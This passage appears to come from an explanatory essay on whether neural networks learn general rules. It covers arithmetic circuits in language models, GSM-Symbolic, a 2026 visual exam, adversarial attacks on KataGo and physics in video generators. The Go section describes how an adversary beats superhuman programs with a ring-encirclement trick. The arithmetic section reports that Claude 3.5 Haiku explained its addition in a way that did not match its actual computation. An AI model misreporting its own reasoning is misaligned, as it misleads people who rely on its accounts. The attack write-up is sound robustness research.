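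Some of this accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened. A stricter version of the experiment gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all images of dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible object would label ordinary photographs of dogs as cats and be wrong almost every time. The network trained on these images was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see but that also occur in ordinary photographs.

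These patterns also predict the label in new photographs, so they are not spurious in the sense used for Waterbirds. An adversarial example can therefore show that a network relies on a fragile feature without showing that the feature predicts the label only in the training set. However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the patterns would predict the label in photographs from another source.

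Later studies disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had also accepted that some attacks might have other causes.

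A network that resists attacks is not necessarily robust to natural shifts. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks that resisted attacks did no better under natural shifts, and they tested their own classifiers only on natural shifts. The 2025 comparison of text classifiers included a third kind of test, random noise. When the researchers dropped or replaced words at random, the discriminative network was consistently robust, while the generative one that predicts text word by word was highly sensitive. The same kind of generative classifier did better on the worst group in CivilComments.

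## Evidence from language models, Go programs and video generators

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained their own networks on data they understood. Commercial language models, video generators and the best Go programs can do far more, but their successes and failures are harder to interpret. Nobody can write down the process that generates human writing or film, so researchers have no complete list of true states to compare with a network's activations. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a problem is new to a model.

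Training also mixes several methods. A current language model first learns to predict text, then trains on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers. A Go program learns from games against itself and searches through possible moves. If such a system follows a rule on problems it has never seen, this is good evidence of competence but doesn't show which part of the training produced that competence.

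### How language models add

Arithmetic has exact rules, which makes it easier to study than most of what language models do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including two versions of Llama 3, as they completed problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer in a single token, without writing out any steps. To find the parts involved, the researchers replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the parts they found accounted for 96% of performance on these problems. In each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough.

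Many of these units respond to simple patterns. One is most active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns, and together the units that respond to them raise the score of 158 above the rest. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into categories like these, although they accepted fairly loose matches. When they switched off all the units in one category, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

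They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers, much as other researchers had concluded about Othello-GPT. But the contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds, because enough accurate heuristics would together give exact answers. For example, if one heuristic places the answer between 150 and 180 and another gives its last digit as 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a second range that overlaps the first can narrow these to one.

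The units in Llama 3 are not that accurate. Sums the model got wrong had more matching units, on average, than sums it got right, so it did not lack relevant heuristics. But on the sums it got wrong, those units gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Some did not respond to sums that fitted their pattern, and others supported the correct answer too weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed these units through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The final set formed gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the model's accuracy depended on heuristics at every point they tested. They did not see the sudden switch to a general method that occurred in the small networks trained repeatedly on modular addition.

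In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 and getting a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits and the stored fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

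This method never carries a 1, but it gives the right answer as long as the estimate is close enough. An estimate that was too far off would probably produce answers such as 85 or 105, which have the right last digit but are wrong by ten. When asked how it had found the answer, the model produced the textbook explanation of carrying the 1, which did not match its calculation.

The Anthropic researchers also found that the same last-digit units were active in very different texts, for example when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. At least for this part of the calculation, this counts against the prediction of the fractured representations hypothesis that language models learn arithmetic separately for each context.

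*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes similar evidence for concepts. A direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet activates for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The paper argues that general mechanisms like this exist alongside crude heuristics in the same model, so the useful question is which the model uses for a particular task.

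These findings all concern what a model computes before it writes a token. Current models can also write out intermediate steps. To add long numbers by the school method, a model needs only to add two digits and a possible carry, then move one column to the left and repeat. Each addition is one of 200 possible cases, so a lookup table would be enough. A model can therefore follow a general rule in writing even if each step inside the network relies on stored cases.

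### Changed names, numbers and clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test, seemed to show that language models only imitate the solutions in their training data. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Oliver has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

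| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not reason logically. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight.

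Phi-2, one of the affected models, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a short program and have a computer do the calculation. Its weakness was probably arithmetic rather than working out which calculation to do. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data.

The reanalysis shows that the originally reported drops were too small and too varied to support a general claim about reasoning. It doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

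Adding irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which the new study did not retest. This effect suggests that the models had learned to rely on a regularity in school problems, that nearly every number matters. The mistake shows that a model chose its operations partly by what such problems usually contain, but not that it can't do the calculation, since a pupil might learn to rely on the same regularity. Apple, where most of the original team worked, did not release these questions, so anyone repeating the test has to write new ones, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did for models from 2026. The resulting scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

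Later models handle changes in wording better. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on rephrased high-school problems. Smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. Difficulty still matters, though. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded versions of 100 hard theorems, and all nine were noticeably inconsistent. The two most consistent, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, reason in writing before they answer. These results fit gradual improvement better than a fixed inability, so the 2024 scores are limited evidence about current models.

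### Easy questions and open problems in 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 much newer models on questions that most people can answer. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each.

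The stricter score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct. If a model is right on five of its six tries at a question, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries leave out the mistake, so its score for that question is 1/3. Its score for the whole group of four questions can't be higher than 1/3, even if it never fails on the other three. Small error rates therefore produce large differences between models on the stricter score.

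The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all 16 correctly for about 70% of groups, but it did so for 92.4%. It was right on all four tries at 97.5% of questions and on at least one of four tries at 97.9%, so nearly all its errors came from about 2% of the questions, which it almost always got wrong. These errors look more like fixed gaps than random slips. Averaged over all 18 models, such consistent failures accounted for about half of the shortfall, and variation between tries accounted for the rest.

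But a model's failure on one question is weak evidence that it will fail similar ones. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail the same version of a question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. All four required the same reasoning, so something specific to that version must have misled them.

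Most wrong answers (73%) came from misreading pictures rather than from faulty reasoning. In another 8%, according to an AI judge, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. These errors are the clearest sign in the exam of reliance on surface cues, and they make up slightly under 1% of all answers, including those of the weakest models.

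Even that figure is higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model failed. People found the questions less trivial than the title suggests. Individuals working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. They did not test people on the other versions, so nobody knows how consistent a person would be over 16 answers.

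Reducing the amount that Gemini 4 Carbon could write before answering lowered its strict score on mathematics and other rule-based tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Much of that model's ability to follow rules reliably seems to come from working through the steps in writing.

In the same year, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples with computer-checked proofs. One is progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the other is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. The systems cannot have memorized these proofs, because nobody had found them before.

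However, a checker can reject failed attempts, so a proof may be the best of many. A system with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, but it would almost never succeed 16 times in a row. The same system can therefore do extremely well when judged by its proofs and still make mistakes on the exam, where the strict score counts even a single failure.

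Repeated guessing alone still cannot explain a long proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, only about one attempt in 23,000 will succeed. To produce such proofs, a system must choose useful steps as well as legal ones, and either apply the rules very reliably or find and repair its own mistakes. These proofs are therefore strong evidence that systems built on language models can use the rules of mathematics far from any example in their training. They do not show whether a single pass through the network contains those rules in a compact form, or whether the same system will account for a changed condition in a riddle.

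### A gap in superhuman Go programs

Go has simple rules that researchers can state completely, which makes a Go program's failures easier to interpret. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures and removes by filling the last empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at the same time.

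In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. The second program lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by steering it into a particular kind of position.

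The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

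A general rule for whether a group is in danger would work for a ring as well as for any other shape. A simple program can start at one stone, visit every connected stone once, and count the different empty points next to them. KataGo's network has to estimate a group's safety by passing information between neighbouring points over many layers. One possible explanation for its mistake is that the network counts this information again after it travels around the ring. For example, if a ring touches three empty points, a count that continued past its starting point would reach six after two laps, making the ring seem safer than it is.

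KataGo learned from games against itself, in which large rings like this rarely matter, so mistakes about them added little to its training error. Similarly, a language network's mistakes on very long strings hardly affect its average loss. KataGo's judgements are excellent on the positions that occur in its own games, so it has learned more than which moves tend to follow one another. But its method of judging groups evidently works in fewer cases than the rule does.

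Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several members of the original team, tested three defences in 2024. The first was a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-built positions with rings. The second used repeated rounds in which a new attacker and a new defender trained against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

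The vision transformer's failure suggests that passing information between neighbours is not the only cause of the problem. The repeated training is more revealing, because the defenders had seen many examples of the danger and still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation. They seem to have learned to recognize particular attacks. This shows that a person and a program can learn very different things from losing the same game, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent cannot find the general rule. The positions may have lacked variety, or the training may have been too short.

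### Video generators and physical laws

Video generators learn from footage of the physical world, and in 2024 OpenAI presented its generator Sora as a step toward simulating that world. That year, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether such models learn physical laws from video alone. To know what the training data contained, they trained their own generators on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. They then gave each generator the first few frames of a video to continue and measured whether the shapes moved according to physical laws.

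For speeds and sizes within the training range, the generators became very accurate with more data and larger networks. Outside the range, they made far larger errors, and neither more data from the same range nor a larger network corrected this. A third test used scenes that combined familiar types of object in new ways. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10%. Here, the variety of the training data mattered more than the number of similar examples.

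When a generator failed on an unfamiliar case, it tended to imitate the most similar training example. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square. Colour and shape always went together in the training videos, so the data did not show which of the two identifies an object. But no object in those videos changed shape, and a generator that had learned this simple regularity would have kept the ball round.

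These generators were small and their worlds artificial. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research generators on film of real events, such as colliding objects and flowing liquids. They compared each generator's continuation with what happened in the real film, on a scale where 100 means a match as close as a second recording of the same event. The best generator scored below 30, and scores were only weakly related to how realistic the videos looked. The generators they tested are now old, and a low score could mean either that a generator hasn't learned a physical law or that it has difficulty rendering an exact scene.

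A more direct test changes one physical quantity and checks whether the right consequence follows. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) ran this test inside small networks whose world they could simulate exactly. In their Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed in front of an observer, who sees only a row of 128 brightness values. They trained a transformer to predict the next row, then tried to move a disc by editing its activations and compared its prediction with the simulator's.

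Probes could read the discs' positions from the activations, but editing the activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs correctly. Edits worked better when the researchers described each disc by the pixels it covered instead of its position in space. The network appeared to shift its recent frames forward and then refine the resulting picture, so it could predict motion without forming a single, abstract representation of where the discs were. Othello-GPT, in contrast, compresses its record of moves into a representation of the board.

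Brodjian and colleagues also trained a second network to turn a simulator state into activations for the first one. When they inserted these activations, the first network did produce the correct next picture. Physical states can therefore control the network, although it does not seem to organize its own calculation around them. In their view, the result differs from Othello because the next picture of two steadily moving discs follows easily from the last few pictures, while the legal moves in Othello depend on the whole game.

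This could explain why a generator can produce convincing motion without learning mechanics, much as the orbit network predicted positions without giving the right forces. Shifting recent frames works well for steady motion but can't predict what would happen if a disc were heavier. The experiment covers only a very simple world, and a network trained on footage in which objects disappear, collide and return may gain more from learning something beyond how to shift frames.

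### Whether scale removes the failures

Larger and newer language models fail less often. On Humanity's First Exam, the share of groups on which a model did not answer everything correctly fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Size is not the only cause, since Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon did better than its larger Gemini 4 Carbon. Better data, further training and more written reasoning may each have contributed, but outsiders cannot separate their effects.

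The video experiments can partly distinguish learning a physical law from imitating the nearest training case, because scaling alone did not enable the models to apply the laws at new speeds. A commercial generator is trained on vast amounts of film that cover a much wider range of cases, so fewer requests fall outside that range. Its failures on ordinary requests could therefore become rare even if it still imitated the nearest case, so a falling error rate would not show that it had learned the law.

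In Go, a large gap can remain even when a program's average performance is superhuman. An ordinary opponent would almost never create the ring by accident, so the weakness hardly affects KataGo's usual results, but an attacker can create it in nearly every game. The failure matters little to someone choosing a program to play or study with, but anyone who has to rely on a system against an opponent needs to know about it.

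How much a rare failure reveals about ordinary behaviour depends on its cause. KataGo fails on a family of related positions, which suggests that it also uses a narrower method to judge groups in ordinary games, where that method happens to give the right answer. A language model that solves a changed riddle five times and fails on the sixth may have a working method that it sometimes doesn't apply. GPT-6.2 Astra gets some questions wrong on almost every try, and these failures are more informative because chance cannot explain them. But they may come from misreading a picture, in which case they reveal little about how the model applies a rule once it has read the picture correctly.
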